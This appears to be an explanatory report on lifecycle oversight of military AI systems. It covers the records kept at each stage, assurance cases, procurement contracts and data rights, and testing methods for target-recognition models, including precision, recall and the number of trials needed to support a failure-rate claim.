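# Lifecycle oversight and technical standards for military AI as a means of transparency

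## What lifecycle oversight is and whom it informs

Lifecycle oversight of military artificial intelligence (AI) means checking a system at every stage, from the first statement of its purpose to its withdrawal from service, and keeping records that someone other than the developer can examine. The practice comes from safety engineering. Diplomats and defence ministries took it up in the 2020s, including in UN resolutions and at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Part of its appeal is that a state that will not show its weapon might still show how it built and tested it.

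### What counts as a military AI system

A military AI system is a weapon, decision aid or other operational military system that depends on AI, together with its software, sensors and operators. The term excludes recruitment software, even when a defence ministry runs it.

The simplest is a target-recognition model, software that marks objects such as tanks or lorries in drone or satellite images. Engineers usually produce such a model by machine learning, in which it picks up statistical patterns from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its errors therefore depend heavily on the examples. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched, warns that these models may perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data, and may behave unpredictably even when the data are good.

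A decision aid combines information from many sources and gives a person a picture of the situation, a ranking or a recommended action. US forces use one called the Maven Smart System. According to Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency described it as a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

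The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, uses a working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. It adds that no definition is universally accepted. Loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target, are borderline cases. Operators usually approve each attack, but Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight.

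The cases overlap because the same recognition model may be used to sort images for an analyst, produce a decision aid's list of suggested targets, and guide a munition. But the cases differ enough that rules for one do not simply transfer to the others. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that decision aids raise issues that the long-running talks on autonomous weapons have left out or barely explored.

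### The stages and the records they leave

There are several versions of the lifecycle. GC REAIM and the AutoPractices Project both start from a nine-stage model by a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body. The model includes separate stages for educating users and for ensuring that political leaders understand the system. As GC REAIM says, the exact labels matter less than the activities. A simpler sequence shows where the records come from.

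| Stage | What people do | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Officials decide what the system is for, where it may operate and how much risk they accept | Use cases, limits of use, risk thresholds |
| Design | Developers divide tasks between person and machine and choose what the screen shows | Design file with reasons for the trade-offs |
| Data | Developers collect, select and label examples | Data card: sources, regions, labellers, known gaps |
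| Training | Developers fit the model to the data | Model card and version number |
| Testing | Testers compare behaviour with stated criteria, in expected and unexpected conditions | Test plan, results, known failures |
| Approval | Lawyers examine lawfulness; a responsible official accepts the remaining risk | Legal review, assurance case, conditions of use |
| Use | Operators employ the system; monitors watch its performance | Logs of outputs and human decisions, incident reports |
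| Updating | Developers change the software; testers repeat the affected tests | Change history, retest results |
| Review and withdrawal | Reviewers compare results with the original purpose, then decide to reuse, pause or retire | Findings, decision and reasons |

A model card or data card is a short record of what a model or dataset is for, how its makers produced and tested it, and what its known limits are. The table lists the records a careful programme would keep. Armed forces already keep many such records for other equipment, though not necessarily in a form that suits AI.

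Real programmes repeat stages in the table. A system that retrains on new data from the field goes through what the AutoPractices Project calls "tiny AI lifecycles", each of which needs its own evaluation and documents. Even a model that is not modified can drift, meaning that its inputs or behaviour change after fielding and make earlier test results less valid.

People also disagree about what "lifecycle" covers. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, published by Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues in June 2026, contrasts two uses of the word. Engineers mean a broadly linear series of phases, with set points for tests and safety checks. Lawyers and social scientists often use it more loosely for the continuing relations among developers, procurement officials, commanders, legal advisers and the people the system affects. The definition chosen affects which records are kept.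 An engineering file would include a recognition model's error rate, while a file based on the wider definition would also include who decided that the rate was tolerable and whether operators questioned the output in practice.

### Choices that precede the moment of use

Legal writing on AI for targeting has focused mostly on use, so Afina (2024) devoted a doctoral thesis to the stages before deployment. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) also looks beyond use and examines the human role across the whole lifecycle. The AutoPractices toolkit builds on that work and defines human agency as three capacities: to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in a given context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can change how the system is used.

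Each capacity depends on decisions other people made earlier. An operator cannot foresee errors in a new region if nobody recorded that the training images all came from one other region. People deliberate less when the designer has the screen show one course of action instead of four. Nobody can override a system if its designers did not include a way to do so. The toolkit concludes that commanders and senior leaders may think they have more agency than they do.

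For Dorsey and colleagues, the decisive choices come even earlier. Before anyone writes code, an organisation has set the system's objectives, its acceptable risk and the division of labour between human and machine. They argue that if the organisation raises questions of control and responsibility only after development has begun, it has already answered many of them implicitly. It may also have failed to ask first whether to use such a system at all.

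A check confined to the moment of use can therefore confirm that a human is present but miss that the person is unable to exercise real control. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, her notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) uses the term "nominal human control" for cases where people appear to perform a legal or safety function but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Her example is decision aids. The operator has the final say over each target but may over-rely on the machine's output and fail to catch its mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

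Some of the literature puts more weight on how systems are used. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* holds that the difficulty with decision aids lies less in their design or first assessment than in how forces use them, because the volume of targeting data they generate alters speed and scale. Sari (2026) argues that with autonomous weapons, the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected for engagement, so an operator cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon. Both arguments rule out relying on good design documentation alone, though neither shows that a check at the moment of use would be enough by itself. The evidence for oversight at the early stages is also limited. The AutoPractices Project drew its recommendations from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 practitioners and scholars, which offer informed judgement about what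 helps but do not measure how much documentation improves a system's performance.

### Three things called transparency

Most armed forces take transparency to mean that operators understand the system. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine divide this kind of transparency into display transparency, which lets a person see in real time what the system is doing, and explainability, which lets someone reconstruct afterwards why it did so. Marijan (2025) adopts this division in *Through a Glass, Darkly*. How much understanding is enough is disputed. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks a commander needs to know only when a system will work and when it will not. Marijan accepts that soldiers need not be programmers but points out that investigators of a possible war crime need some explanation to tell a malfunction from a human fault.

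The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, says that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The word "their" means that each state's own staff do the auditing, and the clause does not commit states to giving anyone else access.

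Marijan uses "external transparency" to mean outsiders learning about the programme, and she finds armed forces far less willing to offer it, sometimes even to allies. A programme can have one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. An operator may find a decision aid's display clear even though nobody documented its training data. An auditor may have a complete file on a neural network whose behaviour no operator can predict. Operators and auditors may both be satisfied with a programme that the public has never heard of.

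The audiences want different things from the same file:

- The operator needs to know what the system is doing now, where its limits lie and what failure looks like.
- The commander decides whether to use the system in a particular place, and needs the conditions in which testers tried it and how it behaved there.
- The auditor needs the records themselves and enough access to compare them with the fielded system, since a tidy file may describe a superseded version.
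- The legislature votes the money. It has little use for raw test logs, but it needs to know whether the programme obeyed the law and its own rules, who accepted the remaining risk and what incidents followed.
- The ally who may fight beside the system or buy it needs its limits and test results. The AutoPractices Project advises governments to run further tests of their own even when an ally has supplied results.
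- The rival needs some assurance that the system will not start or widen a conflict by mistake.
- The public needs to know what the system does to people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for immediate transparency about AI's role in the use of force and its impact on civilians, which design records alone could not supply.

These needs conflict most when the audience is a rival state. Details that help an auditor find a weakness could also help an enemy poison the data or interfere with the system. In 2015 SIPRI suggested a compromise, which Marijan revives, that states could exchange information about their procedures for deploying weapons and about the degree and type of human control. Rivals would then learn something about each other's controls but much less about the systems themselves.

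### The assurance case

An assurance case organises a system's records into claims about the system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, set out a version for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also designated the Department of War), whose AI office employed several of them. Their top-level claim is that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its lifecycle. Developers break that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

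In a hypothetical case for a model that recognises armoured vehicles, the claim is that the model mistakes civilian lorries for armour no more often than a stated limit over temperate farmland in daylight. The evidence is its error rate on an independent test dataset of images that the testers withheld from the developer so that nobody could fit the model to them. The argument is that those images resemble the terrain, season and sensors of the intended deployment. If a commander then sends the model to a desert, the test result remains true, but the argument connecting it to the claim fails, and a reader of the case can see exactly where.

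A reader cannot tell whether the limit was sensible, because the framework lets each programme decide what levels of performance and risk are acceptable. It counts a system as assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence and accept the case. An outsider learns that some stakeholders were satisfied, but not who they were or what standard they applied.

### Rules, certificates and two meanings of verification

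Law, policy, technical standards and certification all bear on these records, but they differ in force. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is law, and it requires the protocol's parties to conduct a legal review of whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. Policy, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, is a government's instruction to its own departments, which the government can amend. A technical standard is an agreed document that states requirements or methods precisely enough for an assessor to judge conformity. Certification is the formal finding that a particular system conforms, and its value depends on who issues it. Marijan warns that vendors are likely to present certificates they have issued to themselves, and that developers can game them. The AutoPractices toolkit has none of these kinds of authority and states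 that its practices do not replace legal obligations.

The word "verification" can cause confusion because it has several meanings in this field. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that it suits its intended use. When Kapusta and colleagues tell developers to verify an improvement and then validate it, they mean confirming first that the change is in place and then that it fixes the problem. In arms control, verification means that an outsider checks whether a state's statement is true, and the term "external verification" distinguishes this from the engineering kind. A programme can complete engineering verification without involving any foreigners, so a ministry that announces a "verified" system may have given other states nothing they can check. Target verification, the duty that Sari discusses, is a third meaning and concerns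 the person or object under attack.

### The claim and the doubt

The case for lifecycle oversight as a transparency mechanism rests on the claim that records made for internal control can also inform outsiders. This claim is somewhat plausible. The records already exist, or should. Dorsey and colleagues argue that they create traceability from planning to operational use, which supports legal review and inquiry after an incident and may eventually make military operations appear more legitimate. A state could release summaries, or show the full records to a few people with security clearance, without handing over the model.

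The main doubt is that outsiders may see only that a procedure exists. Dorsey and colleagues themselves warn that a framework that lists stages without specifying meaningful oversight can create the appearance of responsible governance while constraining nothing. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, similarly criticizes human oversight that satisfies a requirement in name while incentives and automation bias undermine it, and calls for commitments that other states can verify. Marijan thinks evaluation by outside bodies is unlikely in the near term. She describes how Israel, facing press investigations of the AI systems it used in Gaza, said it did not use AI to select targets without human involvement but disclosed little about how the systems worked. Critics were not reassured, and they had no record against which to check the claim.

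## Setting requirements, contracts and design records

An outsider can check a claim about a military AI system only against what officials wrote down beforehand. If nobody recorded what the system had to do, under what conditions, and how often it was allowed to fail, a test has no pass mark, and an auditor can confirm only that the test took place. Much of what an overseer can examine later therefore depends on documents written before training begins.

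The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive also known as JSP 936, gives detailed instructions for this period and covers all defence projects that include AI. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice, so auditors need to check which word applies to each step. The ministry promises to review the directive at least every two years. In a covering note to the November 2024 version, it concedes that many of the supporting tools are still in development and calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will.

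### From purpose to hazards

The file should open with the reason for using AI at all. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry sees a need for a recorded and agreed argument that weighs the risks of AI against those of other approaches. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), recommends that procurement officials also ask whether a system without AI could do the job, and whether the armed force can realistically use the AI within its legal obligations, policies and resources. Later reviewers can then compare the written answers with results. For example, if a ministry buys a recognition model to save analysts' time, it needs to have measured how long their work took without it.

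The next item is the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For a model that searches drone images, these include the terrain, weather, light, season, camera and height, and the other objects likely to be in view. JSP 936 requires a clear description of these conditions, including the distribution of the training and test data, meaning how often each kind of object and setting appears. If planners expect to fly a third of missions at night but only one training image in fifty shows darkness, a reader can see the mismatch before training begins.

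Officials then set limits on performance. The ministry says that each requirement should include how verification and validation will show it has been met, and meaningful measures of acceptable performance in tests and in operation. This is only a recommendation, so a project could follow every compulsory rule on requirements and still leave its error limit vague.

Hazard analysis is compulsory. The team lists the ways using AI could cause harm, including failures that begin in the data, and reports any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. The remedies become further requirements, which may apply to the display or the commander as well as the model. For example, a model might label ambulances as troop carriers because its training images contain few ambulances. More images of ambulances would help, but so might a screen that always shows the original picture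 beside the label, or an order not to use the model near hospitals.

### When nobody can trace a requirement into code

In conventional software, engineers break a requirement down in steps. A system-level requirement might be that an aircraft warns its pilot of low fuel. The high-level software requirement is to show a warning when fuel falls below a stated quantity, and the low-level requirement is to compare the sensor reading with that quantity every second. A programmer then writes the comparison and a tester checks it. An inspector can trace the requirement to the code that implements it, or trace the code back to the requirement.

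Machine learning breaks this chain. There is still a high-level requirement, such as marking armoured vehicles, but nobody writes low-level instructions for recognising one. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, and an inspector cannot identify which ones represent "has a turret". The UK Ministry of Defence admits that traceability is "often lost" at this level, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the requirements passed to it.

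It substitutes an argument about how the model was developed. For learned behaviour, the team must demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. To do this, the team works out what the data must contain for the model to learn the right behaviour, shows that the data contain it, and justifies the training method. Ordinary tracing should continue for the parts that programmers write by hand, such as the display.

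This is weaker than tracing code. A dataset can satisfy every written condition and still teach a model to recognise the churned mud that tanks leave behind instead of the tanks themselves. The ministry similarly warns that, with synthetic data, AI can pick up on different features of an image than a person would. The substitute therefore needs tests to support it. Auditors must also be able to see the data, because the source code reveals little without it.

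The data plan therefore fills much of the role that low-level requirements have in other software. The ministry wants teams to show that data are relevant to the intended use, complete across the likely inputs, balanced and accurate. Balancing the data may mean including more examples of a rare object than would occur naturally, so that a model can learn to recognise it. Accuracy depends on the equipment as well as careful labelling, so training images should come from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the fielded system.

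Teams must keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests and for a separate verification team, which can use its share as an independent test dataset. They must record where data came from, starting at the point of collection, and keep all data that influence the output under version control. Design notes should justify the algorithm's settings and the measure of success that developers chose to maximise. The choice of measure matters because a model tuned for overall accuracy can score well while misclassifying nearly every ambulance, if ambulances are rare in the data.

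### Naming who is accountable

Each of these decisions needs a record of who is responsible for it. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, reduce the IEEE group's nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. At every stage, the project team determines who is accountable, keeps records and logs, and documents key decisions. They apply the model to a hypothetical command system that connects drones, ground vehicles and crewed platforms. During planning, the team decides what the system cannot do and defines the commander's role. If the commander makes no decision about a possible action, the system takes no further action, and testers can check that it follows this rule. The example illustrates the method but is not evidence that the method improves accountability in a real programme.

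In Britain, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system moves from development to operational use, the officer receiving it must understand and accept the risk. Projects must also analyse how they divide functions between people and machines, partly to ensure that humans remain accountable for the effects. The ministry says it cannot prescribe the remaining roles because its organisations differ too much. An overseer may therefore find a senior officer named in the records but no record of who accepted a particular limitation, such as a shortage of night images.

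### A worked requirement

"Reliable target recognition" is a typical vague requirement. A supplier could claim to have met it with almost any model. The version below is hypothetical, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Wording | Evidence to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Intact tracked vehicles with a gun turret, at least 40 pixels long and at least half visible; excludes wrecks, tractors and lorries | Labelling guide and rate of agreement between labellers |
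| Conditions | Named drone camera, 500 to 1,500 metres above temperate farmland, in daylight, without snow | Data card with the number of images for each height, season and region |
| Missed targets | The model marks at least 90% of vehicles in the class | Results on an independent test dataset, broken down by condition |
| False alarms | The model marks no more than 2% of civilian vehicles | Results on the same dataset, with false alarms listed by vehicle type |
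| Confidence | Both limits hold with 95% statistical confidence | Number of separate vehicles tested, and the calculation |
| Outside the conditions | The system shows a warning instead of a label | Trials at night, in snow and with another camera |
| Updates | No new version enters service before it passes the same tests | Version number, list of changes and retest results |

The limits on missed targets and false alarms have to be separate because a single accuracy figure can be high even when most alerts are wrong. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks. A model exactly at both limits marks 9 of the tanks and 20 of the civilian vehicles, so more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong, but its overall accuracy is about 98%. Whether the operator can cope with that many false alerts depends on how common tanks are in the area, which is one reason to describe the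 operating conditions first.

The confidence level determines how much test data is needed. If the true false-alarm rate were 2%, the chance of testing *n* civilian vehicles without a false alarm would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 149 vehicles. To demonstrate the limit, the model must be tested on at least 149 separate vehicles without a false alarm, or on more if it makes any. Multiple video frames of the same lorry do not count as separate vehicles. If the buyer wants the limit to hold in each season, the test needs that many vehicles for each season.

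No one can calculate whether 2% is acceptable. The ministry suggests that one possible basis for accepting an error rate is that the AI poses no greater risk than the technology or human decision-making it replaces. Officials could show analysts the same images and measure how often they mistake a lorry for a tank. But if the model searches a hundred times as many images as the analysts did, it can match their error rate and still make a hundred times as many errors. The file should record who chose the 2% figure and why.

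### What the contract has to secure

The government can hold a supplier to these limits only if they are in the contract, which also sets what the government may look at after delivery. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes a civilian case in which the federal disaster agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time. That contract limited the AI terms the agency could add, so officials could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

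For a military AI system, an overseer would want the contract to give the government:

- the training data, with their labels and origins, which auditors need for checking the data plan and another supplier would need for retraining the model;
- the model parameters, so that testers can run their tests on the exact version in service;
- logs of the system's outputs and the operators' decisions, without which nobody can reconstruct an incident;
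- advance notice of every update, including what changed and which earlier test results it may affect;
- independent testing on data the supplier has never seen, and permission to show the results to auditors and allies.

British policy supports part of this list. It again only recommends that those drafting contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models, and specify who owns these and the tests, but it requires projects to document the origin of training and test data. A project could thus have a complete record of where its data came from but no right to inspect the data. GAO reports that the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to include terms on data and intellectual property in AI contracts, and to use test data that the vendor cannot access.

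Some suppliers cannot hand over everything because they build on other companies' models and software. The UK Ministry of Defence requires them to make a compelling case that these components have not undermined confidence in the result. That case may be the best available evidence, but it gives the auditor only an argument about data that neither the supplier nor the government has seen.

Update notices matter more when AI is bought as a service, because the supplier keeps the model and changes it over time, usually through a cloud platform. Goussac and Boulanin point out that traditional procurement assumes a finished product that the buyer can test and certify. Under a service contract without update notices, an armed force could have a valid test report for a model it no longer uses.

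### Does official guidance ask for these records?

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They invented two programmes. One was a decision aid that combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets, and the other was conventional software for planning flights. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and checked whether the official documents told a programme office what to write, who should do it and when to review it. For each of five concerns, they rated the documents' support for the targeting aid as explicit, partial or absent.

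| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for data origins, labelling quality or dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific detail is in supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, training settings and parameters |
| Monitoring and updating | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
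| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review point |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI and do not affect the pathway as a whole. Without a record that links each release to its data and parameters, a team investigating a targeting failure might be unable to tell a software exploit from poisoned training data. The instructions direct programmes to plan early for the data rights the government will need, but they do not specify the labels and dataset histories that would make those rights useful. Retraining may therefore be infeasible even for a programme that negotiated well.

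Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, with an annex on datasets and stated triggers for retraining and rollback. One of them, who has worked in defence acquisition, rated the documents in force in November 2025 using their own judgement. They did not study real contracts. In practice, a programme office could fill every gap on its own initiative, or ignore the testing guidance that received the only "explicit" rating.

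### Vague requirements, secrecy and late principles

GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions in depth, four of them from the Pentagon. It chose them for variety, so they cannot represent military purchasing in general. One was Maven, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Officials there said the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials then found they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

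Maven's officials also had trouble deciding which data and intellectual property rights they needed. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff, but still wanted more training on the clauses afterwards. Suppliers have commercial reasons to withhold data and models, so a buyer that does not know which rights to request is unlikely to get them. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights, but it was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

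By then the Pentagon had signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Agreements of this type are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The exemption can attract companies that do not normally work for the government, but it also leaves officials to decide which protections to include. GAO had already warned that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

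Even a careful contract may be unaffordable. Proposals for the XM-30, a US Army combat vehicle with AI-assisted targeting, included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and is looking for a cheaper form of licence.

A programme may also add its principles after it has fixed the design, when a new requirement, such as an explanation of each output, may mean replacing the model. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want states to turn their principles into testable requirements before inviting bids. They studied efforts to speed up procurement in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, and found it difficult to establish how states apply their responsible AI commitments within the faster processes. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon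 said its policies on ethical AI applied, but public documents do not explain how officials fitted the reviews into that time. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and includes no explanation of how the country's AI commitments enter the process. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. These reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of the review are public.

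The study relies on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so it cannot show that the missing checks did not take place. It does treat such checks as compatible with speed. A force that buys software in repeated small steps has more occasions to ask who is responsible and whether the evidence is good enough, provided it builds those questions into each step.

They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols. Governments may reasonably refuse to publish the exact limits for a particular weapon, but publishing a general rule that every contract for a recognition model must allow independent testing would reveal almost nothing about any one system. A legislature could then ask the ministry which of its contracts comply.

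## Testing a trained model and system before fielding

The right to test a supplier's model is useful only if the tests produce results that someone can interpret. Testers choose the images, decide what counts as an error, and test the model either alone or with the camera, computer and soldiers it will be used with in the field. Each choice can raise or lower the score, so an outsider may learn very little from a claim of "95% accuracy", even if it is true.

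Two US Department of Defense documents cover this work in detail. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, in which military users try a system in realistic missions, and for live fire testing, which examines how well the system survives attack and how lethal it is. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system.

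Only the manual is binding. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and was still on the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, without amendments in July 2026. The guidebook has always been advisory, but the issuing office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says testers should use it until formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is available. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no replacement. The Department of Defense published a separate volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in September 2025.

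The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produces most target-recognition models, and excludes generative AI.

Testers can measure an aircraft at a few heights and speeds and estimate its behaviour in between, because that behaviour mostly changes smoothly and physics indicates the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. They cannot rely on this method for such models, because no comparable theory exists for a trained model. A small change in an image can produce a completely different label, and the conditions in which the model fails may be scattered among those in which it works. In the guidebook, the Pentagon therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

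### Who may see which data

Take a hypothetical model that marks armoured vehicles in drone images. Under the manual, its developers and testers need four sets of data.

| Dataset | Purpose | Developers may see it | Government testers may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes | Yes |
| Validation | Adjust the model's settings during training | Yes | Yes |
| Test | Measure the trained model | Yes | Yes |
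| Independent test | Measure how the model copes with material new to it | No | Yes |

Developers use the validation dataset to choose a model's settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network. This has little to do with validation in the engineering sense. Because developers keep the settings that score best on this dataset, the model's score on it overstates its performance. The test dataset gives a fairer measure. Developers and testers share it to evaluate the model consistently, but sharing it also allows developers to tune the model to it, even unintentionally.

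The independent test dataset must share no examples with the other three. It should represent real operations, draw on existing military planning scenarios and allow for faulty inputs. It should also mix familiar and unfamiliar examples. For the armoured-vehicle model, it could include images of summer farmland like those used in training, images taken through a dirty lens, and images of a type of lorry that the developers never photographed. Some of the data may be synthetic, provided the test plan identifies which.

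A programme can follow the rule against sharing examples between training and test data and still have a poor test. If the frames of a drone video are divided at random, nearly identical pictures of one tank may end up in both sets. Although no frame appears twice, the model has in effect been trained on the test images. Dividing the data by flight or location avoids this. Test data can also be too unlike the training data, and the Pentagon explains in the guidebook that a model may then fail without the testers learning much. How to measure similarity is still a research topic.

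The manual requires the programme manager to establish a "trusted agent" together with the operational and live fire test organisations. The agent helps develop and maintain the test data, and works with the test organisations to identify data that the developer has not used for training. Those organisations must then reserve this data for independent testing.

The manual does not define the trusted agent or require the agent to be independent of the programme manager, whose programme benefits from a good result. Its wording on secrecy is also inconsistent. In one passage, developers and testers are to share the "test datasets", but in another, testers are to withhold the "test datasets" for independent testing. The second passage presumably means the independent set. An auditor should still check which images a programme withheld, who the agent was, and who paid for the work.

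Withheld data can also lose some of their value through repeated use. If testers report a score after each of twenty revisions to a model, the developer gradually learns which changes raise the score without ever seeing an image. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, which also reduces this problem if the testers withhold the new images until the final test.

### Precision, recall and false positives

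When the model examines a vehicle, there are four possible outcomes. It can mark a tank correctly (a true positive), mark a lorry as a tank (a false positive), ignore a lorry correctly (a true negative) or miss a tank (a false negative). The common scores are different ratios of these outcomes:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the model marks: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
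- Precision is the share of the model's alerts that are correct: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the model wrongly marks: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct.

The manual requires a test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. None is sufficient alone. Accuracy can be high even when most alerts are wrong, and a model that marks every vehicle as a tank achieves 100% recall.

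Developers can usually raise recall by lowering the model's alert threshold, but this also produces more false positives. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose maker earns a bonus for catching attacks. The maker trains it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, and it gives so many false alarms that troops may stop using it. Some developers combine precision and recall in a single figure, the F1 score, which treats the two as equally important, although commanders rarely do. The Pentagon therefore advises testers to find out what the developers trained the model to maximise and compare it with what the mission needs.

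Precision is low when targets are rare, as in the earlier example of 10 tanks among 1,000 civilian vehicles, so it depends on the mixture of targets and civilian vehicles that testers choose. Suppose the armoured-vehicle model has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and testers show it 10,000 vehicles. The table gives the results for two mixtures.

| | Half are targets | One in a hundred is a target |
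|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Targets marked (95%) | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other vehicles marked (2%) | 100 | 198 |
| Total alerts | 4,850 | 293 |
| Precision | 98% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 98% |

Both columns describe the same model. A supplier who tested it on equal numbers of tanks and lorries could truthfully advertise 98% precision, but two-thirds of the model's alerts would be wrong on a road where tanks are rare.

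If *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), precision equals *rb* divided by *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*). A reader who knows *r* and *f* can insert a realistic base rate and estimate precision for any deployment, as long as the vehicles there resemble those in the test, but the advertised precision alone is not enough for this. To keep precision at 98% when one vehicle in a hundred is a target, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.02%, or one lorry in 5,000.

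### How many trials are enough

Demonstrating such a low rate takes many trials. The earlier figure of 149 vehicles for a 2% false-alarm limit came from a formula that works for any failure rate. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it succeeds on *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Testers who want to show that the failure rate is below 1% first suppose that it is exactly 1%. They then ask how long a run of successes would have to be before luck became an unlikely explanation. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 5%, so they solve

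(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The test needs 299 trials without a failure for *p* = 0.01, and 2,995 for *p* = 0.001. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. The false-positive rate of 0.02% in the previous example would therefore require about 15,000 separate lorries without a false alarm.

These are minimum figures. If the system fails once, testers need 473 trials to support the 1% claim at the same confidence. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A programme that stops testing as soon as it reaches a favourable total is exploiting chance, so the plan should fix in advance the number of trials, the permitted failures and the stopping rule.

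Repeated pictures of one lorry count as little more than one trial, and each set of conditions needs its own trials. If a commander needs the 1% limit to hold for every combination of four seasons, three heights and two kinds of ground, the 24 combinations require 299 trials each, or 7,176 in total.

The count may not hold for a later version of the model. The manual requires testers to consider that training is partly random, and that repeating it on the same data may produce a different model. A retrained model might be better on average and still fail on images that the earlier one handled correctly.

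### From the model alone to the system and its operators

Testers begin with the model alone because they can run thousands of images through it cheaply. They calculate its recall and false-positive rate for each condition, then blur, rotate or darken images to see whether the labels change. In metamorphic testing, they check a relation that should hold between outputs, such as a vehicle and its mirror image receiving the same label, so they don't need to know the correct label. In differential testing, they compare similar models and treat a disagreement as a possible fault. Automated searches that use each result to choose the next image are better than a fixed list of tests at finding isolated failures.

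The Pentagon acknowledges in the guidebook that, in some products, government testers cannot query the model separately. They then have to look for typical machine-learning faults in the behaviour of the whole system, where the cause is harder to identify. They may not even know that the system contains a model. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a Washington think tank's study of US testing, warns of such "hidden AI" and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI techniques that raise new problems.

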